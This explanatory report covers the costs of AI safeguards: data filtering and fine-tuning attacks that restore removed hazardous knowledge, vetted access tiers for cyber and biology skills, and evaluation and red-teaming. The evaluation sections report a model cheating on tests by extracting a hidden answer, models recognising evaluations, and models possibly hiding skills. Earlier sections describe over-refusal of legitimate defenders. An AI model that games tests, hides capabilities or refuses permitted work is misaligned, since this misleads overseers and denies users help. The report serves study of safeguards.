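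Later work suggests that the effect of this exclusion can be partly undone. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that further training on the kind of viral sequences its developers had left out partly restored Evo 2's ability to make predictions about those viruses. This shows that someone with suitable data and expertise can restore knowledge missing from an open model. It does not show that the full danger returned, because predicting features of a sequence is a different skill from designing a working virus.

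### How hard the knowledge is to restore

O'Brien and colleagues tested their language models for the same weakness by training them further on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier protections, added to finished models, failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were the most resistant in every test but one. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material.

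The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Computing power is therefore a weak barrier, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a few hundred steps can usually run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute.

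Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. In their largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Replacing the medical tokens with blank markers raised that ratio to 13. The two studies covered different subjects and used different model sizes and comparison methods, so the gap between their results is hard to explain.

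Attempts to go further than filtering have had less success. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to make the truth harder to learn. In many tests, the false text instead raised the models' scores on hazardous questions, possibly because it made them more familiar with biological language.

Data filtering also seems to work poorly against some dangers. Filtering out toxic text does not reliably prevent a model from writing abuse, and can make the model easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but fails for attitudes and styles of response, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data.

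### What the developer pays

Keyword search uses very little computing. With the classifier running on all the flagged text, O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline used 0.83% as much computing as the training run. About 70% of that went to preparation, mainly using Llama to generate training examples for the classifier. Running the classifier took about 0.25% as much computing as the training run.

These figures count arithmetic operations. Measured by chip time, the share is much higher, at about 18%. The filtering job took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 for a training run. Some of the difference between the two measures may come from the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and could have left the more expensive chips idle. At $3 per chip-hour, the job would cost less than $9,000, far less than the expert-selected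 WMDP material that the filter depended on.

Neither of the other two studies gives a percentage. Rathi and Radford call their classifier's cost "a small fraction" of pretraining. It consists of two models of about 224 million parameters each, one reading forwards and one backwards. Reading a token takes roughly a third as much computing per parameter as training on it, so labeling the text for their largest model would add about

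$$\frac{2 \times 224}{3 \times 1{,}816} \approx 8\%$$

to the training computing, not counting the cost of building the classifier. If the same classifier labeled text for a model a hundred times larger, the share would fall below 0.1%.

Filtering is therefore close to a pure fixed cost. A developer has to scan new text for each new model but can reuse its keywords, labels and classifier. OpenAI appears to do this, as Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which describes reusing existing filtering for hazardous biology. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the large laboratories could easily afford such work but are too secretive for outsiders to know how much they do. By August 2025 several developers had mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published exactly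 what they removed or how well their filters worked.

The cost advantage of data filtering over a running filter grows with use. Anthropic's 2026 misuse classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running a model, which would have come to $40 million over four months on Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5. Data filtering would cost that much only if the training run cost $4.8 billion, with filtering at 0.83% of the training cost, or about $220 million, with filtering at 18%.

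The lasting cost of leaving knowledge out is a limit on what the model can do, and mistakes in setting that limit are slow to correct. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier 58 days after launch without changing the model, but a developer that had removed too much text from the training data would have to train the model further or wait for the next one. Rathi and Radford think adding material back would be reasonably efficient for the developer and still expensive for an attacker. A company could then sell a filtered model to the public and reserve a version with the material added back for users it trusts.

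### The effect on legitimate research

General tests show almost no loss, but they are poor at detecting the loss that would matter most. O'Brien and colleagues claim no degradation only for abilities unrelated to biology. They tested high-school and college biology separately and published the result only as a chart. They left virology and medical genetics out of that test because those subjects overlap with the hazardous questions. A virologist who wants help with a vaccine works in that overlap, where a fall in the model's knowledge counts as success in these experiments.

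The filters also removed a great deal of ordinary medical writing. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier rejected a review of infections as a possible cause of Crohn's disease and a study of hepatitis B patients. It also rejected some documents clearly by mistake, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a canceled basketball tournament and a programmers' discussion about protecting software from copying.

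Most of the text the keywords caught was probably harmless. The keywords flagged 8.42% of the web documents. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to remove only the flagged documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, it removed 0.94% of all the web documents, or about one in nine of those flagged. The classifier makes mistakes too, so the true proportion is uncertain. The researchers expect better filters to remove less harmless text, and building them would be a one-time engineering cost.

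The size of the commercial loss is unknown. All three studies used models far weaker than those on sale in 2026, and exam questions are a poor test of whether a model can plan an experiment. The safest inference is that a good filter takes almost nothing useful from most customers, while researchers who study infectious disease could lose much of the model's value.

### Documents that users supply

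A model can make up for some of this loss by using information supplied in the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of hazardous biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with the question. A researcher could similarly attach papers and ask a filtered model to compare or explain them.

Answering questions from a supplied summary is a narrower ability than expertise. The researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the summary, so they test reading more than understanding. A model without the background knowledge may struggle to notice that a paper is wrong or to suggest what to try next. The user also has to find the right papers and pay for the model to read them, which turns part of the capability limit into a recurring cost. At Fable 5's launch price, reading a 10,000-token paper costs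 about 10 cents.

Attackers can do the same, and a model that can search the web may find the documents by itself. O'Brien and colleagues think the model would add little in such cases, since a person could use the same search engine. Circuit breaking stopped their models from using hazardous passages, but it would presumably hinder a legitimate researcher who supplied the same passages. Circuit breaking also failed when an attacker combined supplied documents with further training.

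O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who keep a model on their own servers could store the dual-use material in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. They would not need to train a second model, but they would have to decide whom to trust and pay for the computation each time the model reads the material.

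## Skills reserved for vetted users: Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI already decide which customers to trust with dangerous skills. They leave those skills in the model, use filters and refusal training to keep most customers from reaching them, and relax those safeguards for customers they have vetted. Everyone else faces a capability limit, which the company can raise for one customer at a time.

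### Why the companies check people

The same request can be dangerous from one person and useful from another. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A classifier that receives only the request can't distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory, so it has to serve both or block both. If developers know who is asking, they may be able to serve only the vaccine laboratory.

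Anthropic first restricted a whole model in this way with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to eleven large partners, such as Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It later added about 150 more. When Mythos 5 came out in June, these partners could move to it, while the public got Fable 5, the same model with the filters on.

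OpenAI began with a more open policy. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list of partners with OpenAI's tiered program, which gave more powerful tools to users who passed stricter checks. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, at launch giving its full cybersecurity functions only to a small group of "alpha testers" (Fortune, 2026). The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI would not name its members.

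### Who qualifies

Both companies now sort security customers into tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers introduced in October, and OpenAI has two, under the name Daybreak. The higher tiers cover penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, and writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Review |
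|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In depth, with the US government; no target |
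| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Approval needed |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval, stronger checks |

To qualify for Anthropic's lowest tier, an individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company must give its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access also requires evidence of professional work. A small testing firm without a recognized industry credential must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

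A criminal who stole a vetted customer's account would have the same access as the customer, so the companies also set rules for account security. Anthropic requires customers to replace their API keys, which are passwords for programs, at least every seven days. It will ban long-lived keys for Defense Access customers from December 15. OpenAI requires individuals to sign up for stricter account protection and register a physical security key.

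Neither company lets approved customers pass their access on to others. A security firm needs a second approval from Anthropic before it can use the program's models for a client, and the client usually sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers could prompt the model themselves. OpenAI also bars customer-facing uses of Daybreak and refers companies that want them to a separate partner program.

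By late November, the two companies had largely swapped positions on individual access. Independent researchers could apply to Anthropic to use Mythos 5.2, the newest version, with relaxed safeguards for defensive work. OpenAI had relaxed Astra's safeguards only for Daybreak Red, which is normally closed to individuals. In September, it planned to extend Astra's cyber functions to Blue customers once it was confident of the model's "calibration", and nearly twelve weeks later it was still working on that.

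### What the public goes without

Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, sends flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for both versions on only one test, a set of scientific research tasks. On the other three tests below, it gives a score only for Mythos. All figures are percentages.

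| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 75.3 | 74.6 | 58.7 |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3 | Not given | 67.6, without safeguards |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known vulnerabilities) | 89.6 | Not given | 81.3, without safeguards |
| Protein binder design | 85.1 | Not given | 82.6, without safeguards |

On ordinary scientific work, the public loses less than a point. In cybersecurity, if Opus 5.5 without safeguards is treated as the model that answers blocked questions, the loss is roughly 9 points on the first test and 8 on the second. The loss is probably larger in practice, because the fallback for cybersecurity is the older Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards. On offensive tasks, the loss can be total. Fable 5 made no progress on them in Anthropic's tests at the June launch with the fallback off.

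The limit changed with Fable 5.1, released in September, which can find vulnerabilities but still can't write exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says this is partly why its cybersecurity filters block 60% fewer harmless requests than before.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a more direct measure of refusals, based on how often the company's models carried out advanced requests such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its public safeguards. With the external filters switched off, as they are for Daybreak Blue customers, it completed only 2.0%, because its own training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained further and offers to Red customers, completed 95.0%.

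OpenAI could remove the filters with a setting, but reducing the trained refusals took a new round of training, which produced GPT-5.6-Cyber. The new model scored lower than Sol on one test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a high completion rate shows willingness to help more than skill.

#### Biology and drug development

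Biologists waited longer than security teams for a way around the capability limits. On August 7, two months after launch, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic had advertised these skills in June, saying that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of the company's protein designers' work about tenfold and that 9 of 14 protein targets had yielded strong drug candidates. No outside group has confirmed those figures, but a drug company would have hoped to buy that capability.

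Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had promised access within weeks of the June launch. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the first participants had enrolled. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the program as invitation-only around the time of the September release. By mid-November, researchers could apply. For about five months, then, most professional biologists had no way to access the best model for their field, whatever their credentials.

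### The price of a softer ceiling

This kind of limit is easier to lift than one that comes from filtering training data, because the model still has the skill. Anthropic's announced plans for biology included giving researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on.

But attackers might also unlock these skills, through a jailbreak, a stolen account or a false application. So the developer has to keep paying for filters, monitoring and customer checks for as long as it sells the model.

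Vetting grows with the number of applicants, not with the number of requests they later send. If a review costs V and the developer admits a share a of applicants, the cost of each customer it admits is

$$\frac{V}{a}$$

In an invented example, a review costs $1,000 and half the applicants pass, so the developer spends $2,000 per admitted customer. An individual who brings in $20 of profit a month would take more than eight years to repay that, while a company with 75 users who each bring in $100 a month would take about eight days. A developer therefore has good reason to keep reviews of individuals cheap and to spend its reviewers' time on large companies.

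Vetting also has to be repeated, because Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and requires separate approval for each service that a security firm offers its clients. The delays in Red Team reviews, which Anthropic blames on high demand, suggest that it doesn't have enough reviewers. Customers also do some of the work, since Red Team Access requires them to run background checks and control the devices their testers use. If a company on that plan gives access to a 76th person through Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls below 76.

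Vetted customers don't pay extra for the additional skills. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.2. Anthropic has to recover the cost of vetting from its ordinary margins or accept it as a cost of selling the model.

However, checking customers can have commercial benefits. The June export-control order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended its models for everybody because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality. A company that already knew its customers' nationalities could have complied without cutting off all of them. The government approved Mythos 5's return for a set of US organizations on June 26, five days before Fable 5 came back.

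The remaining loss is the customers who don't get access. OpenAI's restrictions affect defensive cybersecurity, which it sees as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. The people it turns away or keeps waiting are often legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

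Exclusion also affects competition among customers, a cost that doesn't appear in either AI company's accounts. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms once competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A new firm that can't show a year of business has a weaker product than an established rival, however skilled its staff are.

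### How long withholding protects the public

Withholding a skill protects the public only until somebody else offers it. If the first company could have released the skill at time t₀, and other developers release it without restrictions at times t₁ to tₙ, the protection lasts

$$\min(t_1, \ldots, t_n) - t_0$$

A skill stays reserved for vetted users only until the least cautious developer able to build it offers it to everyone. If that developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can take them back.

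Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two Chinese models. Mythos Preview was announced on April 7, so these lags would put a matching open model between early August and early November. The estimates are based on averages and small samples, so they don't show that an open model had matched Mythos Preview by either date.

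The lag may also be longer for a withheld skill than for one sold to the public, because developers that rely on distillation can't collect answers that the public version refuses to give. But withholding routine skills achieves very little. When Anthropic checked the exploit code that had led to the June suspension, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could already write it.

The usual reply is that a few months are useful if defenders spend them fixing security flaws. Anthropic made this case for Project Glasswing, expecting that similar abilities would soon spread to less careful developers. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. The maintainers patched it before Anthropic published the details, and the fix protects everyone who installs it, including organizations that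 Anthropic did not admit to the project. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, so it was paying for the head start as well as forgoing sales.

How much defenders gain depends on how fast they can fix the vulnerabilities the models find. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. CyberScoop reports that customers of Claude Security, a product then running on the public Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At that rate, they would patch about 12,000 in four months and 21,000 in seven. That would be substantial, though OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 serious flaws in the core of a single operating system. CyberScoop also cites a joint report by three security organizations that says defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

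The Claude Security figure is evidence both for and against reserving Mythos, since those customers did the work with a model anyone could buy. Reserving Mythos still kept a better tool from attackers during the patching, which is a good reason to withhold exploit writing for a few months. It is a weaker reason to restrict tools that mainly find and fix flaws, because each defender left out has less time to prepare. Anthropic let the public use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities five months after it announced Mythos Preview, which is consistent with that distinction.

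The reply works less well for biology. A software maker can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, but vaccines usually take much longer than seven months to develop and distribute. Withholding biology skills for a few months mainly gives developers time to build better filters and governments time to decide who should have access.

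## Testing every new model: the bill for evaluation and red-teaming

A developer must know which skills a model has before it can decide which to withhold, so it has to test every model it trains. Most published prices for this work cover computing and are tiny compared with the cost of training. The larger expenses are probably skilled people's time and the tests, which stop being useful as models improve.

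### One-time and repeated costs

An evaluation measures what a model can do, usually by setting it tasks that a program can score. Red-teaming is more open-ended, since people try whatever they think might make the model misbehave. If a suite (a fixed collection of tasks) is good enough to measure N models before they outgrow it, testing one model costs

$$C = \frac{B + H}{N} + R + T + A$$

B is the cost of building the tasks, and H is the cost of timing people on them to measure how hard each task is. R covers the computing for the model's attempts, T the red-teamers' time, and A the analysis and reporting.

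| Part of the bill | When the tester pays | What makes it rise |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks (B) | Once per suite, plus repairs | Stronger models need longer, harder tasks |
| Timing people (H) | Once per suite | Longer tasks, which fewer people can finish |
| Computing (R) | Every model | Longer tasks and more repeat attempts |
| Red-teamers (T) | Every model, and again when safeguards change | More dangerous skills to check, stronger defenses |
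| Analysis and reporting (A) | Every model | Models that cheat or recognize a test |

No developer appears to have published the total cost of testing a single model, so the figures below come from different organizations and cover different parts of that cost.

### What a run costs

The best public accounts of evaluation costs come from tests of agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of these benchmarks at roughly $800 in model usage fees, and the cost of 242 runs at about $46,000. The two totals are similar partly because both come from the leaderboard's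 records, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

Evaluation costs vary far more than averages suggest. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compared the cost of running one model or agent through various tests once.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 coding problems | $4–1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | $7.80–2,829 |
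| RE-Bench | Seven machine-learning research tasks of up to eight hours, chips only | $140–840 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The last two figures assume OpenAI's older o1 models. Spending more doesn't reliably give a better result. On one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 to run got 40% of the tasks right, while one that cost $171 got 42%.

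A single run is also weak evidence of an agent's reliability. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, the success rate can fall from 60% for one run to 25% for succeeding in all eight runs. Running every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and its maintainers have paused adding new models while they work on reliability.

Only part of the cost of evaluating a new model is a safety cost, since developers would run coding and research benchmarks anyway to show customers the scores. Tests for weapons knowledge or hidden misbehavior are entirely a safety cost.

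### Red-teamers, analysts and their budgets

METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a new model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first learn how the model behaves and choose the software that gives it tools. They then launch six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. These should take around a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task needs fixing. Programs and people then look for cheating, and several reviewers check each suspicious attempt. METR does not give a price for this work.

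Reviewing test runs for cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. A tester that skipped the review to save money could have reported the highest figure, which is about 24 times the lowest.

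Prices for red-teaming are harder to find than the hours spent on it. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's 2026 misuse classifiers, which would cost $255,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers. METR lists two smaller exercises, in which its staff tested the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. One person spent three weeks at Anthropic, while a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee each spent three weeks on OpenAI's system. If both worked 40 hours a week, the OpenAI exercise would cost $36,000 at the same rate. These sums leave out the cost of the developers' own staff, who had to arrange access and fix what the testers found.

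Testers' budgets indicate the rough scale of spending but not the cost of testing each model. METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a third-party profile, puts METR's operating budget at around $8.2 million in 2025. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible for an organization of that size. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million in funding. By August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, which also fund incident investigations and research on AI's effects. METR takes no payment for evaluating models, though developers give it free use of them.

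Epoch AI does some evaluation work for developers under contract. It lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for computing, enough for 15 sweeps at the leaderboard's cost of $40,000 each, and a $22.7 million grant in October for general support. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. It has over £15 million in grant funding, but that money is for research into solutions and is a poor guide to what its tests cost.

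#### Days of access

Money doesn't help much if the tester has too little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some outside testers were getting days with a model before release, when they had once had weeks. Testers often shared one connection with a usage limit, so they reached the limit before finishing a thorough evaluation. A few days is also less than METR's usual one to two weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the fact that developers give access voluntarily. Testers therefore have to "stay on their good side" and are in a poor position to ask for more time.

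### Why METR's tasks keep getting more expensive

METR's task suite shows how a one-time cost turns into a repeated one. The first version, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had 170 tasks, and METR recorded how long both people and AI agents took on them. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It normally estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, so a failed attempt costs money without adding a time to the estimate.

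In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. If the changed tasks all came from the first version, METR had to repair or drop 40% of its original tasks within a year. The number of tasks estimated to take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

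Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If METR wants n successful times for a task of h hours, pays w an hour and a share s of attempts succeed, the cost is

$$\frac{n\,h\,w}{s}$$

Timing people on an eight-hour task would cost $4,800, assuming that two successful attempts are needed, half of all attempts fail and pay is $150 an hour. On the same assumptions, timing people on the 26 long tasks that lack measured times would cost at least $125,000. In a 2025 paper, METR projected that AI would be able to complete tasks that take people a month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued. Timing people on one such task would cost about $100,000, not including the cost of designing it.

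For long tasks, timing people may cost more than running models over the suite's whole life. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks got longer. On that estimate, METR's six attempts per model cost 18% of one person's pay for the task. Getting two successful human times costs four times one person's pay if half the attempts fail, so METR would have to test about 22 models before the runs cost more than the timing. The estimate is rough because a model that gets stuck may use far more computing than one that succeeds.

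#### Money or difficulty

In April 2026, the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked why METR hadn't bought more long tasks, since it had the money. The arithmetic above partly justifies the question, because $125,000 is under 2% of even the 2025 budget in Impala's profile. But one reply reports that METR's incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to produce, and another, from METR's side, stresses that money isn't the only difficulty. Few people can finish a task that takes weeks, and most real work of that length depends on colleagues and context that a self-contained test leaves out.

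METR and Epoch AI tried a different kind of long test, MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. In its reply, METR says the tasks are less representative than those in the main suite and that MirrorCode seemed partly saturated (too easy to show differences between the best models) during development. But two weeks after MirrorCode's launch, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave the best score as 56%, so models still had room to improve.

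Cyber tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a popular benchmark in which models exploit serious unpublished flaws. His team would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, and each could no longer be used to test models on unknown flaws once the software's maker fixed it.

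#### How long a suite lasts

If the longest task length that a suite can measure reliably is H, the best model's time horizon is h, and the horizon doubles every d days, the suite lasts for

$$L = d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, at 320 minutes, and found a doubling time of about 89 days since 2024. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. These figures give a life of about 141 days, until roughly mid-April 2026. (METR later corrected an error in its estimates, so the result is approximate.)

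METR's enlarged suite did not remain adequate for long. In a February report, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated. In April, METR said in reply to a forum post that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was too long for the suite to measure accurately. METR added its 16-hour warning in May, 99 days after releasing the suite.

Doubling the length of the longest tasks would extend the suite's life by only one doubling time, about three months. If the cost of timing people is proportional to task length, each further three-month extension costs twice as much as the last. METR can avoid some of that cost by estimating times instead, but this adds uncertainty about the hardest tasks, where uncertainty is already largest.

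### Spreading the bill over a shorter lead

Developers also have less time to recoup the cost of testing a model before another model overtakes it. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, but a lead now typically lasts seven weeks. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some leads are much shorter. Epoch AI's table of records for the index shows that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat it 16 days later.

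Suppose that testing a model costs $2 million, an invented figure. Over a year's lead that is about $38,000 a week, and over seven weeks it is about $286,000 a week, or

$$\frac{52}{7} \approx 7.4$$

times as much. Losing the lead doesn't end sales, so the true increase is smaller if customers stay with the older model, and it is closer to 7.4 if most of the profit comes while a model is the best available.

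Even the higher figure, $286,000, is small for a large developer. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned about $115 million a week from GPT-5 after paying for inference, so the testing bill would take about 0.25% of one week's income. For a developer with a hundredth of that income, the same bill would take about 25%. If the release has to wait for the results, the time matters more to the large developer than the money, especially when its lead is short. Two weeks of testing would use up about 29% of a seven-week lead, compared with about 4% of a year-long one.

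Anthropic shows how often the bill comes round. Between February and early November 2026 it brought out at least ten models, counting the Fable and Mythos versions of one model together:

- Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5
- Claude Sonnet 5
- Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners
- Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2

That is roughly one model a month. If a suite lasted 99 days, a developer that built its own could spread the cost over only about three models, whereas an outside tester can spread it over every company's models.

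Outside evaluations have not kept pace with this schedule. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports for 2025 and only two for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR's other 2026 work on Anthropic's models included time horizons for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and reviews of the company's risk reports. But its time-horizon page, as updated in May, has no measurement for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity. Money was probably not the main limit, since METR raised far more in 2026 and published fewer reports on individual models.

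### Cheaper testing and what it can miss

#### Automated evaluation

Automated graders can reduce the bill considerably. PaperBench uses a language model to apply a marking scheme with 8,316 criteria. Marking one paper costs about $830 with OpenAI's o1 and $66 with the smaller o3-mini. METR already uses language models to flag possible cheating, though people make the final decision.

AI judges could also estimate how long a task would take a person, which would eliminate the cost of timing people. But developers would need to calibrate such a judge on tasks with known times, and METR has very few long ones, so the estimates would have the least evidence behind them for long tasks, which matter most.

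A program that only checks whether the answer is right will also accept a stolen answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores show. Chan warned that models are learning to recognize when they are being evaluated. A cheaper automated test doesn't solve that problem, and running it more often might only repeat a misleading result.

#### Reusing results

A tester can also rely on an earlier evaluation if the new model is similar enough. METR had concluded that modest further development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from AI that automates research or copies itself beyond human control. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement because OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or tools. This approach still requires the developer to describe its changes honestly. It would have been poorly suited to GPT-6 Astra, which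 had a looped architecture and less revealing reasoning.

Small capability gains add up. METR's time horizon estimate rose 18%, from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Five increases of that size would more than double the horizon, although each would look minor on its own. Testers can catch the cumulative increase by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full evaluation.

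#### Testing in tiers

Tiered testing runs cheap checks on every model and expensive ones only when earlier results justify them. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a study of HELM, a large benchmark of language models, in which 100 to 200 times less computing produced nearly the same ranking. The savings are much smaller for agents, where keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed cut the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. No general shortcut exists for tests in which the agent trains models.

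These savings apply to ranking models, not to safety testing. A shortened test can rank two models in the same order as the full test and still miss a rare, dangerous skill in one of them that the omitted tasks would have found. The easiest tasks to leave out are also the cheapest, so dropping them saves the least. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of METR's 82 tasks that take a human under four minutes, so those tasks reveal almost nothing about a leading model. All 82 take less than six hours of human work, compared with at least 248 hours for the 31 longest tasks.

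A first tier can also fail without anyone noticing. If a model hides a skill in the cheap test, or the test uses the wrong tools to elicit it, developers never run the expensive one. They could reduce this risk by fully evaluating a random sample of models whatever their first results, much as OpenAI reviews a random 5% of the activity its probes clear, but each full evaluation would cost as much as before.

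#### Testing the company instead of each model

METR now prefers periodic assessments of everything a company is developing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the first, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. The cost depends on how often METR repeats the assessment, so it wouldn't rise with the number of releases. The assessment also covers models that do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, made a similar argument in a post quoted by Axios, writing that external release is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

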